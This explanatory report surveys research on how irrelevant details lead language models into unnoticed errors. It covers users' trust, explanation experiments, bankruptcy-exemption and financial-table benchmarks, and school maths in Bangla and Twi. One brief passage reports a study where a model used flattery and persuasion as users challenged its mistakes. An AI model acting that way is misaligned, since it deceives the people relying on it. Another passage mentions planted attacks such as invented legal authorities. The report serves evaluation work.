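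The starting rate of 41.7% is also hard to reconcile with the main study. If it held for all the single-message chats, about 98% of the longer ones would have had to fail for total failures to reach 62,557. Either the 2,000 requests were unusually easy or the labeling varied between runs. The number of failures is therefore less reliable than the share that users let pass, which barely changed between the two versions of the paper.

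### Which users react

People who are good at using AI seem to let fewer failures pass. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), a follow-up study of chats up to July 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate each user's skill from the transcript. The least skilled users had failures in 24% of their chats, and 85.6% of those were invisible. The most skilled had failures in 64%, but only 22.1% were invisible. That is about 21 invisible failures per 100 chats for the least skilled and 14 for the most skilled, who also set the assistant harder tasks.

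Part of this result comes from how the ratings were defined. The rating model counted critical assessment of answers as a sign of skill, and a failure counted as visible only if the user reacted to it. A user who writes "that can't be right" is therefore more likely to be rated as skilled and also makes the failure visible. The study can't show how many more errors a passive user would catch after learning to push back.

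Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked at 368,644 cases in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these cases and carried on in the rest. Some of those who carried on may have looked the answer up elsewhere, which a transcript doesn't record. On the other hand, the count leaves out everyone who read an answer and never wrote back.

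Users who wanted to check an answer often had little to check it against. In the same set of answers, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% included a written-out web address. If a user asks "Are you sure?", the reply comes from the same system that made the mistake. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (May 2026) describes a Harvard study in which consultants from Boston Consulting Group tried to expose errors in a model's output. The harder they pushed, the more the model's replies used flattery and other techniques to persuade them, so even a user who has noticed an error may end up accepting it.

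### Judging an answer by its explanation

In an experiment, researchers know which answers are wrong and can ask readers how much they trust each one, whereas most transcripts don't show what a user believed. For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a model's answers, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and between 50% and 63% of them were correct.

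The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was between 0.75 and 0.78 for the models' internal confidence, but only 0.59 to 0.60 for participants who read the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal confidence therefore contained usable information about which answers were doubtful, but most of it didn't reach the reader.

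A second experiment varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. Long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34. A third version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Participants trusted an answer more when the explanation was longer, but they got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

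This result is discouraging for the hope that full working will protect users, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the questions mostly called for knowledge that the participants lacked. In the notebook problem, the working openly shows the blue notebooks being subtracted, and a reader needs no special knowledge to object to that. The experiment didn't test whether people read working closely enough to object.

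*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) came closer to that situation by using hard math, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates who knew the basics but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. The shares of wrong answers accepted can be calculated from the other two columns because half the answers were wrong.

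| What the group saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Full reasoning | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their results only partly support this. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only about two, and the group that saw it made as many correct judgments as the group that saw both sides. The group that saw both sides did accept the fewest wrong answers, but each percentage in the middle columns rests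 on about 100 judgments, so gaps of five or six points could easily be chance. In all five groups, people accepted roughly half of the wrong answers.

Other recent experiments with different tasks point in a similar direction. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made decisions with AI advice and no explanation rated their confidence at 5.86 out of 7 when the advice was right and 5.70 when it was wrong, a difference hardly large enough to make anyone check. However, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports no evidence that the type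 of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. If the type of explanation matters little, rewriting explanations may do less harm or good than the other experiments suggest.

### What readers do with expressed doubt

Readers respond to plain statements of doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues had the models open with "I am not sure", participants were much less confident than when the models opened with "I am somewhat sure", and they were most confident after "I am sure". The researchers then picked out the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' true accuracy.

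This shows what matched wording could achieve, but no participant used an assistant that always matched its wording to its confidence. The method also depends on the model having low confidence in its wrong answers. An AUC between 0.75 and 0.78 means that in nearly a quarter of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong answer had the higher confidence. In those pairs, matched wording would make the wrong answer more convincing.

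The participants' own answers didn't improve either. On the multiple-choice questions they could override the model, but they kept its answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of the same cases. They could tell from the doubtful wording that something might be wrong, but they didn't know enough to correct it. Someone at work could look the answer up or ask a colleague, so a warning may be more useful there than in this experiment.

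A hedge can also discourage people from accepting correct answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" lowered users' confidence and their willingness to accept an answer. But *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites work by Xu and colleagues in which trust increased when a model expressed a medium amount of uncertainty. People may see a modest hedge as a sign of care, which could make them more willing to accept a wrong answer.

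In the chats that Biswas and Lin studied, requests for support and outright disputes were both generally more common after hedged answers, with a slightly stronger link for requests. This fits the idea that expressed doubt encourages checking, but chatbots probably hedge more on difficult questions, whose answers people might query anyway.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* mentions a study by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that the accuracy people observed in a model affected whether they accepted its answers more than its stated confidence did. Silent errors make an assistant look more accurate than it is. If an assistant gets 30 of 1,000 questions wrong and its user notices only three of the errors, the user will think it is 99.7% accurate when it is 97% accurate, and will check its answers less than the true error rate warrants.

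### What unflagged errors and false alarms cost

The time lost to wrong answers depends heavily on what people do with warnings, as an invented example shows. An office asks an assistant 10,000 questions and gets 300 wrong answers. Each wrong answer that nobody catches takes 240 minutes to correct later. If the assistant flags nothing and nobody checks, correcting the errors takes 300 × 240 = 72,000 minutes, or 1,200 hours.

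Now suppose the assistant flags 240 of the wrong answers, along with 500 correct ones. A check takes five minutes and always shows whether the answer is right. Checking all 740 flagged answers takes 3,700 minutes, and the 60 unflagged errors waste another 14,400. The total is 18,100 minutes, about three quarters less than without the flags.

The saving depends on people continuing to check. Only 240 of the 740 flags are justified, so someone who follows them up will find nothing wrong two times out of three. If staff check a share *c* of the flagged answers, chosen at random, the total cost in minutes is

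3,700*c* + 57,600(1 − *c*) + 14,400 = 72,000 − 53,900*c*

where 57,600 is the cost of the 240 flagged errors if nobody checks them. The table applies this to several levels of checking and adds two alternatives. In the last row, the assistant refuses the 740 doubtful questions instead of flagging them, and staff spend 20 minutes finding each answer some other way.

| Policy | Minutes spent on checks or refusals | Minutes lost to uncaught errors | Total |
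|---|---|---|---|
| No flags, no checks | 0 | 72,000 | 72,000 |
| No flags, staff check everything | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Flags, staff check all of them | 3,700 | 14,400 | 18,100 |
| Flags, staff check half | 1,850 | 43,200 | 45,050 |
| Flags, staff check one in ten | 370 | 66,240 | 66,610 |
| Refusals instead of flags | 14,800 | 14,400 | 29,200 |

False alarms would do most of their harm by leading staff to overlook real errors, rather than through the time spent checking flags. If the assistant flagged 3,000 correct answers instead of 500, checking every flag would bring the total to 30,600 minutes, still less than half the original loss of time. But only 7% of the flags would be justified, and if staff responded by checking one in ten, the total would rise to 67,860 minutes.

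This example assumes a rate at which people give up on unreliable warnings, and there are reasons to expect that many would give up. Axios points out that checking can use up the hours an AI tool saves. It also cites research from March 2026 in which service workers failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

Refusals avoid this problem, because nobody can use an answer they haven't received. With these figures, refusing takes less time overall than flagging if staff check fewer than about 79% of the flagged answers. However, 10,000 of the 14,800 minutes are spent on the 500 questions that the assistant would have answered correctly. Each needless refusal takes 20 minutes, compared with five for a false alarm. If the assistant needlessly refused more than 2,640 questions, the office would lose less time with no safeguard.

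The assumption that a five-minute check always succeeds is also generous. An analyst with the original spreadsheet open might succeed, but a student who asked because the problem was too hard, or someone in court without a lawyer, may have no way to tell which answer is right. If staff checked every flagged answer but recognized only half of the wrong ones, the total would be 46,900 minutes, slightly more than if they had checked half the flags without making a mistake.

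## Legal review and financial work

A bankruptcy file may hold bank statements, old leases, letters from relatives and a list of everything in the client's house, and only some of it affects what the client can keep. A company's annual report gives several years of figures for several divisions, and a question about one division in one year may need only two of them. Unused facts are unusual in school arithmetic but common in case files and company reports, usually because another question about the same papers could depend on them. Much of a lawyer's or an analyst's skill lies in deciding which facts matter, and an assistant that takes over the work has to make that decision too.

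### The nephew's savings account

Unlike most legal questions, some questions about bankruptcy have answers that a program can confirm. When people in the United States file for bankruptcy, their creditors can claim any property that the law doesn't exempt. Exemptions include up to $4,450 of a vehicle's value. Federal law has one list of exemptions, each state has its own, and some states bar their residents from using the federal list. The state list that applies depends on where the debtor lived during the 730 days before filing.

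Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues (2026), in *OpenExempt*, encoded federal law and the laws of five states in a form that a program can apply. They also labeled more than 500 possessions by hand with the exemptions that cover each one. The program invents a debtor, writes out the facts as a short narrative and searches the lawful ways of assigning exemptions for the one that protects the most property. The benchmark's 9,765 problems follow five steps of a lawyer's work:

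1. find which lists the debtor may use
2. match each item to the exemptions that cover it
3. work out how much of its value they protect
4. total what remains unprotected
5. write the complete plan that leaves the least unprotected.

In one published problem, Megha and Dalia Joshi filed for bankruptcy on March 7, 2024. They had lived in Arizona since 2012, moved to Wisconsin on September 10, 2021, and moved to another Wisconsin town two days later. They own a speaker worth $400, a cat worth $145, a tapestry worth $1,305 and a pistol worth $195. Two other facts in the problem are irrelevant. For the 28 days after the first move, Megha was in Arizona, where she took a boating course for work and rented a berth for the training boat. The debtor's name is also on a savings account holding $8,150, which the debtor's brother gave to a 14-year-old nephew.

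The task is to list every exemption that could cover each asset. The solution goes as follows:

1. The 730 days before filing began on March 8, 2022. The couple lived in Wisconsin throughout, so they may use Wisconsin's list, and Wisconsin also allows the federal one.
2. The Arizona course ended five months before that period began, and a work trip would not have changed the couple's residence anyway.
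3. The money in the account belongs to the nephew, because the gift was irrevocable. The debtor's name on the account and the tax form that comes to the debtor's address don't change this, so the answer should leave the account out.
4. The four remaining items are worth $2,045. The federal exemption for household goods covers the speaker, the cat and the tapestry, but not the pistol. A federal catch-all exemption and a Wisconsin exemption each cover all four.

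A model that included the nephew's $8,150 account would raise the Joshis' property from $2,045 to $10,195, but the mistake might not change the figure a client cares about most, the value of their unprotected property. Another married couple in the benchmark protects $30,850 with the federal catch-all exemption, which is more than enough to cover the account. The Joshis' unprotected property would therefore be $0 under federal law with or without the nephew's money. A lawyer who checked only that total would miss the mistake, and the Joshis would declare to a court that they own their nephew's savings.

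### Thirteen models with and without irrelevant facts

Servantez and colleagues tested 13 models on sets of 100 cases for each step, with and without irrelevant facts about property or past residences. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a model's claims that are right) and recall (the share of right claims that it made):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

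F1 is hard to interpret for the complete plan. All 26 published scores for that step equal 2*a*/(1 + *a*) to three decimal places, where *a* is a whole number of cases divided by 100. F1 would have these values if precision were 1 and recall were the share of plans the model got right. GPT-5's score of 0.529 with irrelevant facts therefore almost certainly means that 36 of its 100 plans were right, not 53. The last column gives the number of correct plans calculated this way.

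| Model | Unprotected total, F1 without → with | Complete plan, F1 without → with | Plans right out of 100, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.865 → 0.837 | 0.870 → 0.639 | 77 → 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.763 → 0.753 | 0.817 → 0.621 | 69 → 45 |
| GPT-5 | 0.862 → 0.850 | 0.844 → 0.529 | 73 → 36 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.789 → 0.705 | 0.817 → 0.507 | 69 → 34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.555 → 0.467 | 0.601 → 0.462 | 43 → 30 |
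| o4-mini | 0.644 → 0.573 | 0.734 → 0.400 | 58 → 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.511 → 0.557 | 0.611 → 0.305 | 44 → 18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.461 → 0.328 | 0.507 → 0.214 | 34 → 12 |
| o3 | 0.868 → 0.764 | 0.876 → 0.148 | 78 → 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.416 → 0.271 | 0.413 → 0.131 | 26 → 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.297 → 0.154 | 0.276 → 0.058 | 16 → 3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.316 → 0.194 | 0.387 → 0.020 | 24 → 1 |
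| Gemma 3 27B | 0.356 → 0.189 | 0.400 → 0.000 | 25 → 0 |

On average, the models got 49 plans right without irrelevant facts and 20 with them. The best models on formal logic lost far less, but they are also newer. All 13 models here came out in 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released successors.

OpenAI's o3 wrote the most correct plans when there were no irrelevant facts but ranked ninth when they were added. Its score for the unprotected total fell much less than its score for plans. Servantez and colleagues conclude that models can discount irrelevant facts in simpler tasks but make mistakes because of the same facts in a harder one. Another possible explanation involves how models handle assets such as the nephew's account. If a model wrongly includes the account and fully exempts it, the total stays correct and the mistake appears only in the plan. Or a model might list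 the account in its plan with a claim of zero, which a lawyer would probably accept but the grading program might not. The published examples include no wrong plans, so it is unclear how much each of these contributed.

At the first step, finding which lists apply, all six models that the team classes as reasoning models scored higher with irrelevant facts than without. GPT-5 rose from 0.785 to 0.843. Servantez and colleagues suggest that the extra material encouraged more careful analysis. But the program appears to generate new cases for each condition, so the cases with irrelevant facts may have been easier at this step. Chance differences between cases could change a score by a few points, but they could hardly explain o3's drop from 78 correct plans to 8. Deleting the irrelevant sentences from the same cases would be a cleaner test.

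The team also tried adding opinions with no legal force, such as someone's view that an exemption covers an item. These did less harm to o3, which got 62 plans right by the same calculation, but more to GPT-4.1, which got 14. The program graded only the final answer, so a warning earlier in a reply would not have changed these scores.

### People without lawyers

In a law firm, somebody usually sorts the facts before asking the question. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that legal benchmarks use facts that have already been sorted. The benchmark questions present the facts in a sensible order, leave out irrelevant ones, and make the stage of the proceedings clear. High scores therefore show how well a model might serve a lawyer, but many people hope that AI will help those who can't afford one.

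At least one party had no lawyer in 27% of US federal civil cases between 2000 and 2019. In state courts, which receive about 20 million civil cases a year, the figure is roughly three quarters. In a survey, judges and court clerks complained that filings from people without lawyers omit material facts and bury others in long narratives. In an experiment with a mock online court, lay people reported legally relevant details less effectively than trained lawyers given the same facts, although some did better than the lawyers.

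Lou and Shin took 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark based on law school exams, and added sentences about beautiful scenery. In one version, they put 10 or 30 of these sentences before the question and the same number after it. In another, they put two between consecutive sentences in the question and two between the answer choices. The filler contained no numbers, instructions or legal terms. They chose scenery as a best case because nobody could mistake it for evidence.

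Lou and Shin tested three small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini) and report a general decline in accuracy. However, the models' ranking changed, and the same filler sometimes raised one model's score and lowered another's. With 100 questions, chance could easily produce a difference of several points. They also removed all line breaks from the padded questions, which may have made the answer choices harder to tell apart. They describe the experiment as a primer for discussion and draw no firm conclusions from it.

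Results may also be mixed because irrelevant material can turn wrong answers right as well as right ones wrong, as in the formal logic tests. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that this can happen while average accuracy stays the same. Suppose that filler makes one model lose 12 correct answers and gain 9, while another loses 9 and gains 12. The first model's score would fall by three correct answers and the second's would rise by three, although the filler changed 21 results for each. A person with a single case would care more about those 21 changes than about the change in the total score.

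Lou and Shin also tested typing errors, and GPT-4.1-nano began several replies with "Likely a typo..." although the prompt asked for only the answer. This is one of the few recorded cases of a model pointing out odd input unprompted. A misspelled word is easier to recognize as odd than a true but irrelevant fact, so a model may not make the same remark about the nephew's account.

More broadly, Lou and Shin claim that better models could widen the gap between people with and without lawyers, because progress on tidy questions mostly helps those who can supply them. The bankruptcy results offer some support, since the model that did best on clean cases was among the worst on cluttered ones. A benchmark without irrelevant facts would therefore have pointed users to the wrong model. But Lou and Shin rely partly on AbstentionBench's result for reasoning models, which concerns unanswerable questions.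 Reasoning helped when facts were merely irrelevant, as in the formal logic tests. An assistant in a real conversation can also ask questions, which none of these tests allowed. Researchers could measure whether the gap is growing by giving successive models the same cases in a lawyer's version and in the client's own words.

### Ignoring a fact that matters

A model that ignored anything unusual could pass every test that adds irrelevant facts, but it would be a dangerous legal assistant. A long statement may mention in passing both that the defendant wore a gray jacket, which rarely affects sentencing, and that he turned himself in, which often does.

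In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) therefore divide changes to a case into those that should alter the legal answer and those that should not. For the first kind, they built 8,000 pairs of Chinese criminal cases. In one pair, they edited a bribery case by adding, among other things, that a suspect had surrendered voluntarily. Article 67 of China's Criminal Law then applies, so a model that lists the same articles as before is wrong.

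When a case was changed in a way that should alter the answer, GPT-5.2 listed exactly the right legal articles 69.1% of the time. It may have misjudged some of the original cases too, so this doesn't show how many of the errors came from ignoring the new fact. A separate test used groups of articles that are easy to confuse, such as those on theft and fraud. In cases where at least one article in the group applied, GPT-5.2 left out an applicable article 39.4% of the time and chose a similar but wrong one 6.4% of the time. The prompt's instruction to select only the articles that applied may have encouraged the omissions.

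Neither of two changes to the prompt reduced both kinds of error. When Chen and colleagues gave the model worked examples, omissions fell to 35.3% but wrong selections rose to 7.5%. When they had it reason through the law step by step, omissions rose to 42.2% and wrong selections stayed the same.

Their main test of changes that should not matter used planted attacks, including invented legal authorities and commands to reach a particular verdict. A model that withstands those attacks could still be misled by a true but irrelevant remark about a savings account, and the reverse is also possible.

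Legal authorities can be irrelevant details, since a search may return a law that no longer applies or one that covers a different kind of case. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, found that medical models reliably benefited from verified sources, while legal models had trouble telling useful citations from misleading ones and were overconfident when the context changed. In their view, the difference arises because legal work often depends less on inference than on knowing whether a source applies.

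### A figure from the next column

Financial tables put irrelevant figures beside the relevant ones, in the same units and under similar labels. The invented company below has two divisions, and an analyst asks an assistant for the packaging division's 2025 operating margin, which is operating income divided by revenue.

| $ million | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging revenue | 400 | 500 |
| Packaging operating income | 48 | 50 |
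| Labels revenue | 320 | 440 |
| Labels operating income | 32 | 55 |

The correct margin is 50/500 = 10.0%. If the assistant uses revenue from the wrong year, it gets 50/400 = 12.5%, and if it uses revenue from the wrong division, it gets 50/440 = 11.4%. All three are believable margins for a packaging business, and the arithmetic is correct in each case, so checking it with a calculator would not reveal the error.

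The wrong year is the most harmful error here because it makes a falling margin look like a rising one. The 2024 margin was 48/400 = 12.0%, so the true margin fell by two points, but the incorrect 12.5% suggests a rise of half a point. If the analyst expects revenue of $600 million next year and applies the 12.5%, they will forecast operating income of $75 million instead of $60 million, which is 25% too high.

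Researchers regularly see AI systems answer financial questions with data from the wrong period or table row. *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (2026) calls a planted error of this kind, such as giving the 2023 figure as the answer for 2022, a "numeric neighbor trap." *Fin-RATE* (2026) and *FinSAgent* (2026), which study questions about US company filings, each have an error category for data from the wrong fiscal period. According to *FinanceComplexQA* (2026), many failures occur after a system has found relevant evidence. The system may read the wrong row of the right table, or find the right company but miss the period, and its answer can be "fluent and still reverse the investment implication."

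These error categories don't show that the neighboring figure caused the mistake, since a model might also misread a table with only one column. Showing the cause again requires comparing the model's answers with and without the irrelevant material.

### Tests with surplus charts and altered tables

Tang, E and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with images in *FinMMR*, a benchmark of 4,300 financial questions whose tables and charts appear as images. For some questions, they added images that appeared near the one with the answer in the same research report. An analyst who gave an assistant several pages of a report would create a similar situation.

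Tang and colleagues compared results with and without the extra images for one model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B. On the main test set, the images lowered its accuracy from 57.2% to 47.2% on hard questions, from 73.0% to 61.4% on medium ones and from 61.6% to 53.6% on easy ones. The largest loss was from 77.8% to 64.7%, on a smaller set of 207 medium questions. The paper gives this loss as 12.35 points, but the two scores are 13.05 apart. They accepted only answers within 0.2% of the correct value, so some of the errors may be rounding mistakes, but these would presumably occur with or without the extra images.

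In another test on the 207 questions, the model discarded irrelevant images before answering, which raised its accuracy to 71.6%. It picked the right image for 152 questions and answered 124 of those (82%) correctly. On the other 55, it got only about 24 right. Some of those questions may have been harder anyway. But when a model discards the chart it needs, the problem becomes a missing fact instead of an irrelevant detail, much as when GPT-5.2 left out applicable laws.

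*V-FiLLM* (Larsen, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) uses financial tables in text form. A program generates the tables and questions and records which cells each answer uses, so it can alter other cells without changing the answer. It can empty cells, overwrite them with values such as 10<sup>12</sup> or the word "ERROR", swap in rows from other companies, or replace digits with similar-looking letters, as faulty scanning software does. Another variant leaves the table unchanged and adds rumors or remarks about other companies to the question.

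Altering the numbers in a table lowered open-source models' scores by up to 47 points, and imitation scanning errors did the most harm. The largest drop isn't typical, and an ordinary filing contains few cells that read "ERROR". The altered cells were irrelevant in the strictest sense, because a program had confirmed that the answer didn't use them. They still deserve a flag. An analyst asking about something else would want to know that a small company's accounts showed revenue of a trillion dollars, because the rest of the table might be wrong too.

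*TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on spreadsheets from many fields, with code and other tools available. Some of its changes to the tasks add irrelevant material, such as a column with a similar name but a different meaning, or rows marked as not being observations. Others rearrange the data without changing its content. The most robust model, Claude Sonnet 5, failed on 9.1% of the altered versions of tasks it had solved in their original form. This average covers both kinds of change and includes some failures that would have occurred if the model had retried the unaltered task.

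Their other test used questions with necessary data removed or contradictory values added, so the right reply was to decline or ask for clarification. A clear refusal with a valid reason scored 1, a warning followed by a speculative answer scored 0.5, and anything else scored 0. The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged 24.2%. Since any valid warning scored at least 0.5, the user got no valid warning that the data could not support an answer in at least 51.6% of cases.

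### Who checks, and what a check would find

The chance that someone will discover a given mistake depends heavily on who asked the question. The table shows the usual arrangements, though they vary between firms and courts.

| Who asks | Who checks the answer | What a useful check involves | When a mistake would surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer | The lawyer responsible, then the other side and the court | Rereading the file with the legal rule in mind | Before filing, or when somebody objects |
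| A person without a lawyer | Often nobody before filing | Knowing which facts the rule depends on | At a hearing, or after the case is lost |
| A professional analyst | A senior colleague | Tracing each figure to its row, column and period | At review, or when later results miss the forecast |
| A private investor | Often nobody | The same, with less practice | Perhaps never, since a loss has many possible causes |

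In a bankruptcy, a trustee questions the debtor a few weeks after filing, and creditors can object to the exemptions. The trustee might well ask about the nephew's account, because the debtor would have listed it. An asset that the assistant wrongly dismissed as irrelevant is harder to find, because the bankruptcy papers would not mention it.

Lou and Shin point out that people without lawyers write the questions most likely to cause errors and are also the least able to notice those errors. A litigant may even find a wrong answer more convincing if it matches their own mistaken idea of the law. Lawyers can at least adjust how much they trust a reply, although general studies of user trust suggest that people do this poorly when they can't judge the subject themselves.

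Many routine checks would also miss these errors. A reviewer who checks that each figure in the margin calculation appears in the company's report will find the $400 million revenue in the table. Every fact about the nephew's account is also in the file. To catch the errors, the reviewer has to confirm that the figure is for the right year or that the account belongs to the debtor, which takes longer than confirming that it exists. The company's auditors won't catch the analyst's error either, because they examine the company's accounts and not the calculations that others make from them.

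The wrong margin could go unnoticed for a year. When the packaging division reports another 10% margin, the analyst's 12.5% will look like an optimistic forecast, and people rarely go back to check the inputs of a forecast that missed. As a simple precaution, the analyst can recalculate the previous year's margin by the same method and compare it with a trusted figure. This would reveal whether the method consistently uses the wrong column, but it wouldn't catch a one-off mistake.

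Using a second model as the reviewer may not help much. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) describes a test in which models looked for errors in financial documents. The best model, GPT-4o, had an F1 of only 48.3% overall. On errors that required financial reasoning, such as a claim about passenger growth that contradicted a table elsewhere in the document, its F1 was 38.0%. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

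A model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. In *RealFin* (2026), the small finance model CFGPT2-7B correctly answered 75.2% of a set of questions from a financial analysts' exam, but its reasoning was right only about 10% of the time. Its average confidence score was above 81. A reviewer who spot-checked only the answers would have trusted the model far more than its reasoning justified.

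### Missing incidents

No public report of a legal or financial mistake seems to trace the error to an irrelevant detail. The well-known legal incidents involve fabricated citations. Lou and Shin mention several, including one from April 2026 in which a leading law firm acknowledged that a court filing contained errors caused by AI "hallucinations". An invented case is a different fault and much easier to discover, because the other side can look it up and find that it doesn't exist.

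To trace a mistake to an irrelevant detail, a firm would need the original question, the same version of the model, and repeated runs with and without the detail. Few firms keep all of this, and those that do have little reason to publish it, since case files and client accounts are confidential. A lawyer who finds such a mistake in a draft will probably just delete the line. The lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that these mistakes are rare.

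## Homework

Students often ask an assistant for help because they can't solve a problem themselves, which also makes it hard for them to judge the reply. A lawyer or an analyst mostly wants the result, but a student may copy the working or try to learn the method from it. A student who learns a wrong method may later repeat the mistake in a test. Teachers may also deliberately include an unnecessary number in a problem to test whether students can decide which numbers they need.

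Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025, and 54% said they had used chatbots for help with schoolwork. According to the California School Boards Association's *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help*, 10% did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21% did some and 23% a little. More than 40% had used AI for math problems, according to The New York Times' *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). Digital Watch's *AI use among students surges as chatbots reshape schoolwork* gives Pew's earlier figures as 13% in 2023 and 26% in 2024, but those covered only ChatGPT, so the increase is probably smaller than it looks. Parents are not a dependable check, because many don't know their teenager uses a chatbot. In the same Pew survey, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, but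 only about half of parents said their teenager did.

### School problems in Bangla and other languages

Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025), in *BanglaMATH*, collected about 1,700 problems in Bangla from workbooks and exams for grades 6 to 8. They wrote versions of 60 of these, 20 from each grade, with one to four irrelevant details added. Each detail contained one number and fitted the story. With two details, accuracy fell by about 20% for both DeepSeek V3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two best models on the full collection. With more than two, DeepSeek V3 lost more than Gemini. The 20% could mean percentage points or a share of the original score. A model that started with 48 of the 60 problems right would fall to 36 or about 38, respectively.

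In one problem, Mintu and Sentu are playing with toy cars. If Sentu gave Mintu two cars, they would have the same number. Instead, Sentu takes two of Mintu's cars and then has twice as many as Mintu. Mintu must have started with 10 cars and Sentu with 14, and both models gave this answer. The first irrelevant detail is that the boys had fewer than 25 cars in total. They had 24, so this doesn't change the answer. With this detail, Gemini answered 6 for Mintu and 10 for Sentu, and its explanation was that no other pair met both conditions. This pair fails the second condition, because Sentu would end up with 12 cars and Mintu with 4. Checking the numbers against the story would have revealed the mistake, but a student who trusted the explanation would have had no reason to check.

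When the question included all four details, Gemini wrongly replied that there was not enough information, but the user can at least see that it didn't solve the problem. DeepSeek V3 answered 6 and 14, which fits neither condition.

The example is weaker evidence than it seems. Elsewhere in the paper, Prama and colleagues list the same problem, without any added details, among those that every model got wrong. Gemini and DeepSeek both answered 6 and 10 there, so Gemini may have been switching between two answers even without the added details. The answer key for that list also swaps the boys' cars, so grading mistakes could have affected other results. The prompt told the models to give only the answer, so the test can't show whether they would have warned a student.

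A newer test suggests smaller losses, though not in Bangla. For *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) rewrote 248 school problems with new numbers in nine languages, and made a second set with one irrelevant sentence added to each problem. They switched the models' reasoning off or set it as low as possible. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with the irrelevant sentence. Most models did worst in Twi, a language of Ghana.

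| Model | Average of nine languages | English | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 86.2 → 85.4 | 94.4 → 93.2 | 70.6 → 69.1 |
| GPT-5 | 75.9 → 75.0 | 92.8 → 88.0 | 38.5 → 37.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.7 → 71.1 | 83.1 → 81.0 | 51.5 → 49.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.5 → 74.6 | 91.5 → 90.4 | 43.2 → 36.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.2 → 70.3 | 92.7 → 89.7 | 38.0 → 28.1 |

DeepSeek V3 lost three points in English and ten in Twi, but GPT-5 lost more in English than in Twi, so the effect is not always worse in a less common language. For most students working in Twi, the model's low accuracy even without the irrelevant sentence is a much bigger problem.

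Small models still do badly in Bangla. In *DAGGER*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026) added irrelevant details to Bangla problems and tested seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The ordinary models lost between 3 and 41 points, and the two reasoning models lost between 14 and 20. The most harmful details were amounts of the right kind of object, but belonging to someone else. The altered problems had an average of 2.7 irrelevant details, far more than most homework does. GPT-4.1 found an average of 0.21 in the team's unaltered training problems.

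### What learners do with a tutor's mistakes

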